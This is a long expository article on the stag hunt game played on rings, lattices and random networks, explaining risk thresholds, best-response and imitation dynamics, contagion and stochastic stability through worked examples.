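# The stag hunt on lattices and networks: how position, neighbours and repetition change the threshold for cooperation

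## The stag hunt, its risk threshold and what a lattice adds

In game theory, the stag hunt is a two-player game in which each player chooses between a risky venture, which succeeds only if the partner joins too, and a smaller reward that is certain. Economists use the game to study coordination, biologists to study cooperation, and philosophers to study the social contract. In the classic treatments, any player may meet any other. Since the early 1990s, researchers have also placed the players on lattices and networks, where each one repeatedly meets the same few neighbours, and asked whether this makes the risky venture easier to start and sustain. The answer depends heavily on how the players revise their choices. On the same lattice, one revision rule can spread cooperation through the whole population while another eliminates it.

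### From Rousseau's hunters to a payoff matrix

The stag hunt takes its name from a story in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), in which early humans hunt a deer together. Everyone understood that the hunt needed each man at his post. But if a hare ran past, the nearest man would chase it and hardly care that his companions lost the deer. Rousseau used the story to show how little such people thought about the next day.

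The philosopher Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, presented the stag hunt as a problem of trust. Two hunters choose without knowing each other's choice. A hare hunter gets a hare whatever the partner does, a lone stag hunter gets nothing, and a share of the stag is worth more than a hare. Skyrms found the same structure in David Hume's example of two neighbours who could drain a shared meadow. Each would do his part if he could count on the other, but digging alone is wasted work.

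Four numbers describe any game of this kind. The letters R, S, T and P come from the literature on social dilemmas and stand for reward, sucker, temptation and punishment (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, 2017). Each cell below gives the row player's payoff.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | R | S |
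| **Hunt hare** | T | P |

The game is a stag hunt when R > T ≥ P > S. The condition T ≥ P allows a hare hunter to do slightly better when the partner hunts stag, because then nobody competes for the hares.

In the stag hunt R > T, so a player who is certain that the partner will hunt stag has no reason to do anything else, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma T > R, and a player gains by defecting even against a partner who is sure to cooperate. Leibo and colleagues distinguish two motives for refusing to cooperate, greed (T > R) and fear (P > S). The prisoner's dilemma contains both, and the stag hunt only fear.

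### The risk threshold

How certain does a player have to be? Suppose that a share q of the partners a player may meet hunt stag and the rest, 1 − q, hunt hare. The average payoffs are

- for stag: qR + (1 − q)S
- for hare: qT + (1 − q)P

Stag pays at least as well as hare when

qR + (1 − q)S ≥ qT + (1 − q)P.

Moving the terms with q to the left and those with 1 − q to the right gives

q(R − T) ≥ (1 − q)(P − S).

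On the left is what a stag hunter gains over a hare hunter in meetings with stag hunters, and on the right what a stag hunter loses in meetings with hare hunters, each weighted by how often such meetings happen. Solving for q gives

q ≥ (P − S) / (R − T + P − S).

The right-hand side is the risk threshold, q*. Both R − T and P − S are positive in a stag hunt, so q* lies strictly between 0 and 1. It is low when a failed hunt is only slightly worse than a hare, and high when a shared stag is only slightly better than a hare. In Skyrms's example, where a shared stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3 in any case and a failed hunt is worth 0, q* is 3/4.

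The threshold q* also applies to beliefs. In the model from *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017), two players each estimate the probability that the other will hunt stag, choose the better action given that estimate, and move the estimate towards what they then observe. If both start above q*, both hunt stag, which raises both estimates, so they keep hunting stag. If both start below q*, they settle on hare in the same way. If one starts above and the other below, the outcome depends on the details of the learning rule.

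Everyone hunting stag and everyone hunting hare are both Nash equilibria, because no player gains by changing action alone. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten gave two criteria for choosing between equilibria, which can select different ones. All stag is payoff-dominant, because R exceeds P and everyone is better off there. Risk dominance assumes a player who has no idea what the partner will do and treats the two actions as equally likely. Stag then earns (R + S)/2 on average and hare earns (T + P)/2, and the action with the higher average is risk-dominant. Equivalently, setting q to one half in the inequality above shows that stag is risk-dominant when q* is below one half, and hare is when q* is above it.

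The literature uses these terms loosely enough to cause mistakes. *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026) uses the size of stag's "basin of attraction", which is 1 − q*, so a larger number means a safer stag. A footnote in Peysakhovich and Lerer has the inequality backwards. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes all hare as the risk-dominant equilibrium of the stag hunt in general, but in its own example, with R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold is 1/(4 − T) and stag is risk-dominant for every T below 2. In the standard illustration in Leibo and colleagues (R = 4, S = 0, T = 3, P = 1), the threshold is exactly one half, so neither action is risk-dominant. Which action is risk-dominant therefore varies between stag hunts, and q* has to be calculated for each game.

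### Two games with the same threshold

Two sets of payoffs serve as worked examples from here on.

| | R | S | T | P | R − T | P − S | q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running game | 1 | −0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Safe-hare game | 20 | 0 | 13 | 13 | 7 | 13 | 0.65 |

The running game has the same form as the simulations in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2008), with R fixed at 1 and P at 0. When S = −T, as here, the threshold equals T. The safe-hare game is closer to Rousseau's version. A hare is always worth 13, a shared stag 20 and a failed hunt nothing. Hare is risk-dominant in both games because it earns more on average against a partner who is equally likely to choose either option. It earns 0.325 to stag's 0.175 in the running game, and 13 to stag's 10 in the safe-hare game.

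For a player who compares the two actions against the same partners, the games are interchangeable. The advantage of stag over hare is q − 0.65 in the running game and 20(q − 0.65) in the safe-hare game, so it has the same sign at every q. The games differ in how much players earn. In the running game, a hare hunter with eight neighbours earns nothing if they all hunt hare and 5.2 if they all hunt stag. In the safe-hare game, the hare hunter earns 104 in either case. Changing the units doesn't remove this difference. Shifting and rescaling the safe-hare payoffs until R = 1 and P = 0 gives T = 0 and S = −13/7, about −1.86, which still differs from the running game. Players who copy neighbours with high incomes may therefore behave differently in the two games, although q* is the same, so later sections return to both.

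### The well-mixed baseline

A population is well mixed when everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Szabó and Fáth's review *Evolutionary games on graphs* points out that a large population is effectively well mixed if every player meets all the others, or if every player meets only a few partners chosen at random each round. Having few partners therefore creates structure only if players keep the same partners from one round to the next.

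The usual model of change in such a population is the replicator dynamics, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978. An action's share grows at a rate equal to its average payoff minus the average payoff in the whole population. With two actions, and x for the share of stag hunters, this becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(payoff of stag − payoff of hare).

Biologists read the equation as a model of reproduction, with payoffs as numbers of offspring, but it also describes players who imitate each other. Each player compares payoffs with one other player, picked at random, and if the other earned more, copies that player's action with a probability proportional to the difference. Players with different actions meet at a rate proportional to x(1 − x), and the payoff difference determines how many of those meetings lead to a switch. Roca and colleagues ran this rule on a network where every player is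 linked to every other and got the outcomes that the equation predicts.

For the running game the equation is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − 0.65).

The share of stag hunters, x, stays constant at 0, 0.65 and 1. At x = 0.6 the rate of change is −0.012, so the share falls, which lowers the payoff of stag further. At x = 0.7 the rate is +0.0105 and the share grows. The rest point at q* = 0.65 is therefore unstable. A population that starts above it ends up all stag, and one that starts below it ends up all hare. The safe-hare game follows the same course at twenty times the speed.

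A well-mixed population that starts with equal numbers of stag and hare hunters therefore ends up with no stag hunters in either game. Roca and colleagues start most of their simulations from this even split, so it is a convenient baseline. If stag hunting survives from the same start on a lattice in the running game, the well-mixed model cannot explain it.

Laboratory groups behave much as the baseline predicts. In the experiments Skyrms summarises, people played repeatedly against randomly assigned partners. He reports that stag was the most common choice in the first round, and that groups almost always moved to the equilibrium favoured by their initial mix of choices.

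Under the replicator dynamics, a population cannot move from all hare to all stag, because near all hare the hare hunters earn the most and any few stag hunters disappear. Random mistakes can eventually carry a population across the threshold in either direction. When mistakes are rare, a well-mixed population spends nearly all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium, which is then the stochastically stable one. For a game with q* = 0.65, that equilibrium is all hare. In *The Stag Hunt*, an address to the American Philosophical Association, Skyrms (2001) took this as a reason to doubt the model and argued that cooperative hunting may well have begun in small populations whose members did not meet at random.

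### Rings, lattices and random networks

On a network, each player is a point, and a link joins any two players who play each other. *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (2026) gives the usual conditions: links run both ways, no player is linked to itself, and a path of links connects every pair of players. In each round, a player picks one action and uses it against all its neighbours. Its payoff is the sum or the average of its payoffs from those games. On the structures below, every player has the same number of neighbours, so using the sum or the average doesn't change who earns more than whom.

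The simplest structure is a ring, where each player has one neighbour on either side, or two on either side in a denser version. On a square lattice, each player occupies one square of an endless grid and has either four neighbours (north, south, east and west) or eight, counting the diagonals. On a triangular lattice, each player has six neighbours, arranged in a hexagon. Simulators usually join opposite edges of a lattice so that nobody is at a border. In a random regular network, every player also has the same number of neighbours, but they are chosen at random.

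| Structure | Neighbours | Clustering coefficient | Stag neighbours that make stag pay (q* = 0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, one neighbour each side | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ring, two neighbours each side | 4 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Square lattice | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Triangular lattice | 6 | 2/5 | 4 |
| Square lattice with diagonals | 8 | 3/7 | 6 |
| Large random regular network | any | close to 0 | as for a lattice with the same number |

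The last column shows a rounding effect that is unrelated to geometry. Neighbours come in whole numbers, so the share of stag hunters around a player can take only a few values. With eight neighbours, 65 percent would be 5.2 players, so stag is the better choice only when at least six neighbours hunt it. The effective threshold is therefore 6/8, or 0.75, as it would be for any q* above 0.625 and up to 0.75. Six neighbours suit the running game best, because the threshold is then 4/6, or 0.667, only slightly above q*.

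The clustering coefficient is the probability that two neighbours of a player are also neighbours of each other. On the square lattice with four neighbours it is zero, because any two of a player's neighbours are either diagonal to each other or on opposite sides of the player. With eight neighbours, diagonals count as links, and there are 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs of neighbours. Each neighbour is linked to the next one around the player, which gives 8 linked pairs. The northern and eastern neighbours are also linked diagonally, as are the three similar pairs, which adds 4. No other pairs are linked, so the clustering coefficient is 12/28, or 3/7.

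In a large random regular network this probability is close to zero, because links are placed at random among many players. Szabó and Fáth describe such networks as locally like a tree, with branches that rarely rejoin. A lattice differs from a well-mixed population in two ways: players keep the same partners, and those partners may be linked to each other. A random regular network shares only the first feature, which makes it useful as a control. Roca and colleagues criticise earlier work for comparing lattices only with well-mixed populations, which cannot show which feature is responsible for a difference. They also compare each lattice with a random network of the same degree (the number of neighbours each player has).

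On any of these structures, the share of stag hunters in the whole population no longer determines a given player's payoff. For example, nine stag hunters might occupy a three-by-three block on a square lattice with diagonals, among 10,000 players who otherwise all hunt hare. They make up 0.09 percent of the population, and in a well-mixed population they would disappear almost at once. On the lattice, all eight neighbours of the player in the middle hunt stag. The players in the middle of each side have five stag neighbours, a share of 0.625, which is just under the threshold of the running game, and those at the corners have three. The eight outer players would therefore do better hunting hare, yet the middle player earns as much as anyone can. Whether the block shrinks or spreads depends on whether players act on their own prospects or on the middle player's high payoff.

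### Update rules and the two meanings of "Markov"

An update rule states how a player revises its action. The rules in this field fall into three families.

- Under **best response**, a player takes the action that pays most against what its neighbours are doing now.
- Under **imitation**, a player copies the action of a neighbour, with a preference for neighbours who earned more.
- Under **learning from its own rewards**, a player keeps an estimate of what each action has paid it so far and comes to favour the one with the higher estimate.

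The families of update rules require players to have different information. A best responder must know the payoff matrix and see what its neighbours do, but not what they earn. An imitator must see what its neighbours earn but need not know the matrix. A reward learner needs neither. Szabó and Fáth also distinguish rules that can introduce an action nobody nearby is using from rules that cannot. Imitation cannot, so once no stag hunters remain, imitators hunt hare permanently unless someone makes a mistake. Best response can in principle, and how far an action then spreads from a small group depends partly on the network's contagion threshold. The modeller also chooses whether players revise their actions all at once or one at a time in random order, and on a lattice the two schedules can produce quite different patterns.

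Once the network, the game and the update rule are fixed, the population is a Markov process, meaning that the probabilities for its next configuration depend only on the present one. In a well-mixed population of N players, the configuration is just the number of stag hunters, so there are N + 1 possible states. When one player revises at a time, the number of stag hunters changes by at most one. On a lattice, the configuration must record which players hunt stag, which gives 2 to the power N possibilities, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for a ten-by-ten lattice. This is much of the reason researchers usually simulate lattices instead of solving them exactly. For reward learners, the configuration must also include each player's estimates.

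Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, defines a Markov game by a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and all players' actions, and a reward for each player. Each player tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. Littman's example is a simple two-player football match on a four-by-five grid, where the state consists of the players' positions and who has the ball. Shapley had introduced such games earlier as "stochastic games", according to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*.

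The word "Markov" thus describes two different things. In a lattice population, players stay in place and the pattern of their actions evolves by a rule the modeller has fixed. In a Markov game, the state is the situation in which the players act. An ordinary payoff matrix is a Markov game with a single state. In the grid-world games that learning agents play, the state includes the agents' own positions, which they change by moving.

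When the game has more than one state, hunting stag takes a sequence of actions, such as walking towards the stag and waiting beside it for the partner. Leibo and colleagues therefore sort the players' policies (complete rules for what to do in each situation) into cooperative and defecting ones, and measure the average long-run reward each kind earns against each kind. These four averages take the places of R, S, T and P, and if they satisfy R > T ≥ P > S, the same formula as before gives a threshold q*.

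## Theory: players who best-respond to their neighbours

If players best-respond, the three-by-three block of stag hunters described above lasts two rounds in the running game. The eight outer players switch to hare in the first round, and the middle player, whose neighbours now all hunt hare, switches in the second. Whether such a group shrinks or grows under best response depends on the game and the network. Economists worked out most of the conditions in the 1990s, starting with a population that had no network.

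### Rare mistakes in a well-mixed population

Weidenholzer's *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (2010) restates the 1993 model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob in terms of best response. The population is finite and well mixed. In each period, each player has some chance to revise. A player who revises best-responds, but with a small probability ε mistakenly plays the other action. The long-run outcome depends on whether moving the population from all stag to all hare takes fewer mistakes than moving it back.

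Suppose 101 players play the running game. Each meets the 100 others, so stag pays at least as well as hare when 65 or more of those others hunt stag. Starting from all hare, 65 players must hunt stag by mistake before anyone else has a reason to join them. Starting from all stag, 35 mistaken switches to hare are enough. Each remaining stag hunter then has 65 stag hunters among their 100 partners, so the two actions pay the same, and one more switch to hare can tip the whole population. When ε is small, the probability of 35 mistakes is roughly proportional to ε³⁵ and the probability of 65 mistakes to ε⁶⁵. The ratio of the second to the first, roughly ε³⁰, goes to zero as mistakes become rare, so all hare is the stochastically stable outcome.

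Ellison (2000) turned this counting into a general method in *Basins of Attraction*. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of configurations from which best response alone leads to it. The basin's radius is the smallest number of mistakes that takes the population out of it, and its coradius is the number needed to get into it from the least favourable starting point. If the radius exceeds the coradius, the equilibrium is stochastically stable, and the expected wait to first reach it is of order (1/ε) to the power of the coradius. In the example, all hare has a radius of 65 and a coradius of 35. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so it gives no answer for some games. Comparisons of this kind remain the standard tool. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026), for example, compares how hard each equilibrium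 is to escape to find the stable one when players care about risk as well as average payoff.

Because of this exponent, the population can take a very long time to reach its long-run equilibrium. If all 101 players revise in every period and err once in a hundred times, the chance that at least 35 of them err together is about 10⁻⁴³ per period. With 1,001 players, leaving all stag takes 350 simultaneous mistakes. Kandori, Mailath and Rob gave the example of the QWERTY keyboard, which many people consider inefficient but which has so many users that independent mistakes will not displace it in any reasonable time. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluded that history largely determines play in large populations with uniform matching. A large well-mixed population that has reached all stag will therefore stay there in practice, although all stag is not stochastically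 stable.

The count also depends on mistakes being equally likely in every state. Bergin and Lipman objected that players who dislike the current state may experiment more. Suppose that in the group of 101, hare hunters err with probability ε and contented stag hunters with probability only ε². Leaving all stag then takes the equivalent of 70 ordinary mistakes, while leaving all hare still takes 65, so all stag becomes the stable outcome. Kim and Wong showed that adding a third action that is worse than both others, whatever the partner does, can also change which outcome is stable.

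### Two hare hunters on a ring

Ellison compared the well-mixed population with players on a ring, each of whom meets only a few neighbours on either side. With one neighbour on each side, a player in the running game hunts stag only if both neighbours do. Suppose two adjacent players switch to hare by mistake while everyone else hunts stag, and all players revise their choices in every round. Part of the ring then changes as follows (s for stag, h for hare).

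| Round | Ten adjacent players |
|---|---|
| 0 | s s s s h h s s s s |
| 1 | s s s h h h h s s s |
| 2 | s s h h h h h h s s |
| 3 | s h h h h h h h h s |

The two original hare hunters stay with hare because each has the other as a neighbour. The stag hunters on either side of them each have one hare neighbour, so they switch, which gives the next player on each side a hare neighbour. The group of hare hunters grows by two players per round and covers a ring of 101 players after 50 rounds, without any further mistakes.

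If players revise at different times, a single mistake can start the process. The lone hare hunter has two stag neighbours and will return to stag if it revises first, but if a neighbour revises first, that neighbour switches to hare, forming a pair. Even if the process needs two adjacent mistakes at once, an error rate of one in a hundred produces such a pair somewhere on the ring about once every hundred periods. In the well-mixed population, the corresponding chance was 10⁻⁴³ per period.

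Moving back from all hare to all stag is much harder, because any two adjacent hare hunters who survive will convert the ring again. Breaking up every pair takes at least one mistake for every two players, or 51 on a ring of 101. For a ring of N players with k neighbours on each side, Weidenholzer gives a coradius of at most k for the risk-dominant equilibrium and a radius of at least N/(k + 1). The expected wait to reach that equilibrium is therefore of order (1/ε)ᵏ, and the exponent doesn't depend on N. Hare hunting takes longer to spread around a longer ring from a single pair, but a longer ring also has more places where pairs can arise.

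The number of mistakes needed to move from all stag to all hare is fixed, while the number needed to return grows with the ring, so the two objections to the well-mixed model no longer apply in large populations. If stag hunters err with probability ε² on the two-neighbour ring, reaching all hare takes the equivalent of two mistakes of probability ε, whatever the size of the ring. Weidenholzer showed that adding a dominated third action doesn't change the outcome either.

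The ring favours hare in the running game only because hare is risk-dominant there. In a game with q* = 0.4, one stag neighbour out of two makes stag the better choice, and two adjacent stag hunters would convert the ring just as quickly. In any two-action stag hunt, the ring and the well-mixed population have the same stochastically stable outcome but differ in how soon they reach it. Experimenters have since tested this with people on circles and lattices.

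### Growth by small steps on a square lattice

On the square lattice with four neighbours, two adjacent hare hunters do not convert anyone. A stag hunter beside them has one hare neighbour and three stag neighbours, a stag share of 0.75, and keeps hunting stag. Hare can still take over if players occasionally make mistakes, and Weidenholzer sets out Ellison's argument for this.

If two diagonally adjacent players hunt hare by mistake, the two players who neighbour both of them see two hare hunters among their four neighbours and may switch, which completes a two-by-two square. Each player in the square then has two hare-hunting neighbours and keeps hunting hare. The square grows only after another mistake. If a player next to one of its sides errs, the next player along that side also has two hare-hunting neighbours and joins. On a longer side, the whole row fills in the same way. The hare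 block expands through a series of single mistakes, however much time passes between them.

A hundred single mistakes, one after another, take far less time to occur than a hundred at once. Ellison's modified coradius accounts for this by subtracting the radius of every resting point the population passes on the way. On this lattice it is 2, so the expected wait is of order (1/ε)², whatever the size of the lattice. To leave all hare, players must make at least as many mistakes as there are players along the shorter side, because as long as one complete row and one complete column of hare hunters remain, hare spreads back from the point where they cross.

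### Which networks are fast

Ellison's comparison suggested that small neighbourhoods make the process fast. Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, proved that the number of neighbours is not the decisive property. Their main results use the logit rule, which Blume had applied to lattices in 1993. Under this rule, a mistake becomes exponentially less likely the more payoff a player loses by making it. The expected wait for convergence grows exponentially with the height of a barrier. As players switch one by one, the running total of payoff they have given up reaches a maximum somewhere along the route. The barrier's height is the lowest such maximum over all possible routes.

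Suppose everyone starts out hunting stag in the running game, on a square lattice with four neighbours. Their formula then gives a group of hare hunters a penalty of 0.5 for each link between a member and a stag hunter, minus 0.6 for each member.

| Hare hunters | Links to stag hunters | Payoff given up in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 2, side by side | 6 | 1.8 |
| 3, in an L shape | 8 | 2.2 |
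| 4, in a square | 8 | 1.6 |
| 9, in a square | 12 | 0.6 |
| 16, in a square | 16 | −1.6 |

The first player to switch to hare loses 1.4, because it earns 2.6 where it could have earned 4. The next two lose 0.4 each, which brings the total loss to 2.2. The fourth completes a two-by-two square, so it has two hare neighbours and gains 0.6 by switching. In each new row after that, the first player to switch loses 0.4 and the others gain 0.6 each, so the total loss never rises above 2.2 again. Physicists call this nucleation, in which a droplet tends to grow once it reaches a critical size. The critical size depends on the game and not on the size of the lattice, so the barrier is 2.2 whether there are a hundred players or a million.

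In a large random regular network with four neighbours, a group of hare hunters can't close squares in this way, because the network's branches rarely rejoin. Almost every new member has only one hare neighbour and gives up 0.4. A group of m hare hunters gives up a total of 1 + 0.4m, which rises until the group makes up a substantial part of the network. The barrier is proportional to the number of players, and the wait grows exponentially with that number, much as in a well-mixed population.

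Montanari and Saberi's theorem covers both cases. The barrier stays below a fixed bound on every network that fits into a space of some fixed dimension with no link longer than a fixed length and no region too crowded. This includes all the rings and lattices described so far. When hare is risk-dominant, the barrier on a random network with k neighbours per player grows in proportion to the population if (2q* − 1)k < k − 2. The left side measures the bias towards hare, and the right side is the net number of border links that each new member adds to a group without loops. In the running game, the condition holds for every k ≥ 3.

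They also examined small-world networks, which are lattices with some extra links to more distant players. If long links are common enough, the barrier is again proportional to the population, at least when the bias is small. If most of the extra links are short, hare spreads across most of the network much as it does on a lattice, but small, densely linked pockets of about log n players, in a population of n, delay the last stage of its spread.

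The square lattice with four neighbours and the random network have the same number of links per player, and both have a clustering coefficient of about zero, so neither property can explain why one is fast and the other slow. The difference lies in how many links a group must have to the outside as it grows. This number grows more slowly than the group on the lattice, but in proportion to the group on the random network.

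When the error rate stays fixed instead of shrinking towards zero, the population is perfectly coordinated only part of the time. *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* proves that, on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the share of time spent perfectly coordinated increases with that number. More neighbours therefore make coordination more reliable once the population has reached it, but the move to the risk-dominant equilibrium may take much longer.

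### How far an action spreads without mistakes

All these waits depend on how far best response can spread an action without mistakes. On the two-neighbour ring it spreads the action to everyone after the first pair, but on the four-neighbour lattice it stops at every completed rectangle. Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, identified a threshold that separates the two cases on any network. His model assumes an infinite population in which each player has finitely many neighbours and nobody makes mistakes. An action spreads contagiously if some finite group can start it and best response then carries it to everyone. The network's contagion threshold is the largest share of neighbours an action can require and still spread this way. Morris also showed that the order in which players revise does not affect the threshold, apart from exact ties.

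The calculation uses p-cohesive groups, in which every member has at least a share p of its neighbours inside the group. If players adopt an action only when at least a share q of their neighbours use it, the action can't spread into a group that is more than (1 − q)-cohesive, because every member has less than a share q of its neighbours outside. On the square lattice with four neighbours, the players on one side of a straight line form a 3/4-cohesive group, because those at the border have three neighbours inside and one outside. Only an action with q no greater than 1/4 can spread into it. With eight neighbours, a player at the border has five inside and three outside, so the limit is 3/8.

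| Network | Contagion threshold | Hare spreads from a finite group in the running game | q* at which a straight border stands still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, one neighbour each side | 1/2 | yes | only 1/2 |
| Square lattice, 4 neighbours | 1/4 | no | 1/4 to 3/4 |
| Triangular lattice, 6 neighbours | 1/3 | no | 1/3 to 2/3 |
| Square lattice, 8 neighbours | 3/8 | yes | 3/8 to 5/8 |

Morris gives the thresholds for the line and the square lattices, and the same reasoning gives 1/3 for the triangular lattice. In the running game, hare needs a share of 1 − q* = 0.35 of a player's neighbours, which is below the thresholds of the line and the eight-neighbour lattice but just above that of the triangular lattice. A lattice's threshold gets closer to one half as neighbourhoods grow, reaching 5/12 with 24 neighbours and 7/16 with 48. On an endless branching tree, the threshold is 1 divided by the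 number of neighbours. An action that spreads quickly there reaches players who have only one neighbour in the group that has adopted it, and it stops with them.

No network has a contagion threshold above 1/2. If players adopt an action only when more than half of their neighbours have adopted it, each switch removes more links between adopters and non-adopters than it adds, so the number of these links falls by at least one. That number is finite at the start, because the initial group is finite and each of its members has finitely many neighbours. The action therefore stops spreading after a finite number of switches.

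For the stag hunt, this means that if q* is above one half, no network lets stag spread by best response from a finite group to an infinite population. The network can still affect how well groups of stag players hold out against neighbours who play hare. If players instead copy successful neighbours, stag can spread even when q* is above one half.

Stag can still survive without spreading if everyone in a group that is at least q*-cohesive plays it. In one of Morris's examples, regions form a chain, and each player knows everyone in their own region plus one person in each of the two neighbouring regions. With five players to a region, each has four neighbours inside it and two outside. Four out of six is 0.667, slightly above q* in the running game, so five stag hunters in one region keep hunting stag indefinitely even if everyone else hunts hare.

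Contagion also affects the long-run outcome when players make mistakes. *Contagion, network cohesion and long run stability in evolutionary games* identifies it as one of the mechanisms that make the stable outcome the same on different networks. Without contagion, the outcome can change. *On the Formation of Interaction Networks in Social Coordination Games*, by Jackson and Watts, gives a very simple network on which equilibria that are not risk-dominant are also stochastically stable. This can happen on a star, where each outer player's only neighbour is the centre. If the centre switches by mistake and the outer players revise before it switches back, they all follow. One mistake is enough in either direction, so all stag and all hare are both stochastically stable, whatever q* is.

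Convergence can be fast without contagion, however. Morris points to Young's result that convergence is fast if every player belongs to some small, close-knit group, even if these groups have no links with each other. Mistakes then convert each group separately.

### The running game on two square lattices

With eight neighbours, a stag hunter on a straight border has five stag neighbours, one fewer than stag hunters need in the running game to keep hunting stag. The border players therefore switch to hare, the next row becomes the border, and hare advances by one row per round. A three-by-three block of hare hunters is enough to start this advance. Its corner players have three hare neighbours, the minimum for hare to be the best response, so they stay with hare. The stag hunter outside the middle of each side also has three hare neighbours, so it switches. The players next to it follow,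 then those diagonally outside the block's corners, and the block becomes five by five. A two-by-two block survives without growing, but one well-placed mistake beside it can start the advance.

If q* were 0.6, a player would need only five stag-playing neighbours out of eight to choose stag, and the same border would stand still. Raising q* from 0.6 to 0.65 takes only a small change in payoffs, but on this lattice it determines whether stag players can hold a border.

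With four neighbours, a stag hunter on a straight border has three stag neighbours, as many as it needs, and a hare hunter on the other side has three hare neighbours, so neither switches. The corner player of a square stag island has only two stag neighbours and switches to hare. This leaves the players beside it with two stag neighbours each, and they switch in the next round, so the island erodes diagonally from all four corners. A ten-by-ten island disappears in nine rounds, compared with five on the eight-neighbour lattice, where whole sides switch at once.

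Every finite stag island on the four-neighbour lattice eventually disappears in the same way, because it always has a corner. Morris notes that no finite group on such a lattice is more than 1/2-cohesive. On a lattice with joined edges, a band of stag hunters at least two rows wide that runs all the way round survives because it has no corners.

Hare islands persist because even their corner players have two hare neighbours out of four, and hare needs a share of only 0.35. A connected hare group of irregular shape grows to fill the smallest rectangle that encloses it and then stops, as Montanari and Saberi describe. The lattice can therefore hold rectangles of hare hunters surrounded by stag hunters, but not the reverse.

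### Random starting patterns

Hare islands can't grow on the four-neighbour lattice without mistakes. Even so, Lee and Valentinyi showed in 2000 that if each player has some fixed probability, however small, of starting with the risk-dominant action, that action almost certainly takes over the whole of a large enough lattice by best response alone.

An isolated rectangle of hare hunters cannot grow, but a random pattern contains many other hare groups. When one of these lies against a rectangle's side, the stag hunters between them have two hare neighbours and switch, merging the two into a larger rectangle. The longer a rectangle's sides, the more likely each is to touch another group. A very large lattice almost certainly has a place where the mergers don't stop. The rarer hare hunters are at the start, the larger the lattice has to be, so on a small one the process can end in a mixture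 of stag and hare hunters.

With eight neighbours, such luck is unnecessary. If half the players start with hare, any given three-by-three block has a 1 in 512 chance of being all hare, so a 100 by 100 lattice contains about twenty such blocks on average.

On a large enough four-neighbour lattice, the initial share of stag players does not affect the outcome, provided that both actions are present, and stag wins only if q* is below one half. In the running game, a start with 80 percent stag therefore leads to all hare on the lattice, whereas in a well-mixed population it leads to all stag, because 0.8 exceeds q*. The lattice helps stag in a game with q* = 0.4 and a start with 20 percent stag, which would end in all hare in a well-mixed population. Blume's simulations of best response from random starting patterns, published in 1995, also ended at the risk-dominant action most of the time.

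The chain of regions again behaves differently. If each region has five players, and each player is equally likely to start with stag or hare, on average one region in 32 starts with only stag hunters, and these regions never switch in the running game. The lattice has no finite groups that are sure to keep hunting stag, which is why Lee and Valentinyi's result holds there.

### Players who can leave

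Best response selects the risk-dominant action in these models partly because a stag hunter with hare neighbours cannot move away and does best to hunt hare too. In Ely's model, which Weidenholzer reviews, players can move. The population lives on two islands, and a player who revises chooses both an island and an action. If everyone is hunting hare on one island and a single player moves by mistake to the empty island and hunts stag there, the others' best response is to follow and hunt stag too. Returning to all hare requires a large share of the population to make mistakes at the same time, so stag is stable in the long run even though hare is risk-dominant.

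The result depends on free movement. Anwar limited how many players an island can hold, so that not everyone can move to the better one. If the limit is tight, players on both islands end up hunting hare. If it is loose, one island fills to capacity with stag hunters, and the players left on the other hunt hare. In the notation used here, the threshold is again q*. In a large population, stag hunting lasts if one island can hold more than a share q* of all players, which means more than 65 in the running game with 100 players.

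## Theory: players who copy successful neighbours

The three-by-three block of stag hunters on the eight-neighbour lattice vanished in two rounds when its members best-responded, but it survives if each player instead copies whoever earned most in its neighbourhood, itself included. In the running game, the middle player earns 8. The corner players earn −0.25 and could get 1.95 by hunting hare, but they copy the middle player and keep hunting stag. The hare hunters next to the middle of each side see a stag hunter earning 3.05, more than any hare hunter nearby, so they switch and the block grows. In the safe-hare game, the block survives but doesn't grow, because hare hunters earn 104 and no stag hunter they can see earns more than 100.

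An imitator judges an action by the payoffs it has given other players, whose positions may be more favourable. Stag hunters surrounded by stag hunters get R, the highest payoff in the game, from every meeting, so stag tends to spread wherever such players are visible. How visible they have to be depends on who meets whom and on whom the players copy.

### Random pairs in a well-mixed population

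Copying alone does not help stag. Weidenholzer points out that players in the original model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob already copied the action that had earned more on average across the population. Everyone in that model interacted with everyone else, and the risk-dominant action still prevailed in the long run.

Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching*, changed only how players meet. In each round the population splits into random pairs, and each player's income comes from that single meeting. Players still copy the action with the higher average income. Weidenholzer explains the result with a simpler rule in which players copy the single best earner.

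Suppose everyone hunts hare and two players switch to stag by mistake. If they happen to meet, each earns R, and every player who revises copies them. Two mistakes can therefore convert a population of any size. Moving back takes enough hare hunters to ensure that no two stag hunters meet, which is at least half the population. With 100 players, it takes 2 mistakes to reach all stag and 50 to leave it. All stag is the only stochastically stable outcome in any population of six or more. This argument doesn't depend on the risk threshold, so it works equally for q* = 0.65 and q* = 0.95.

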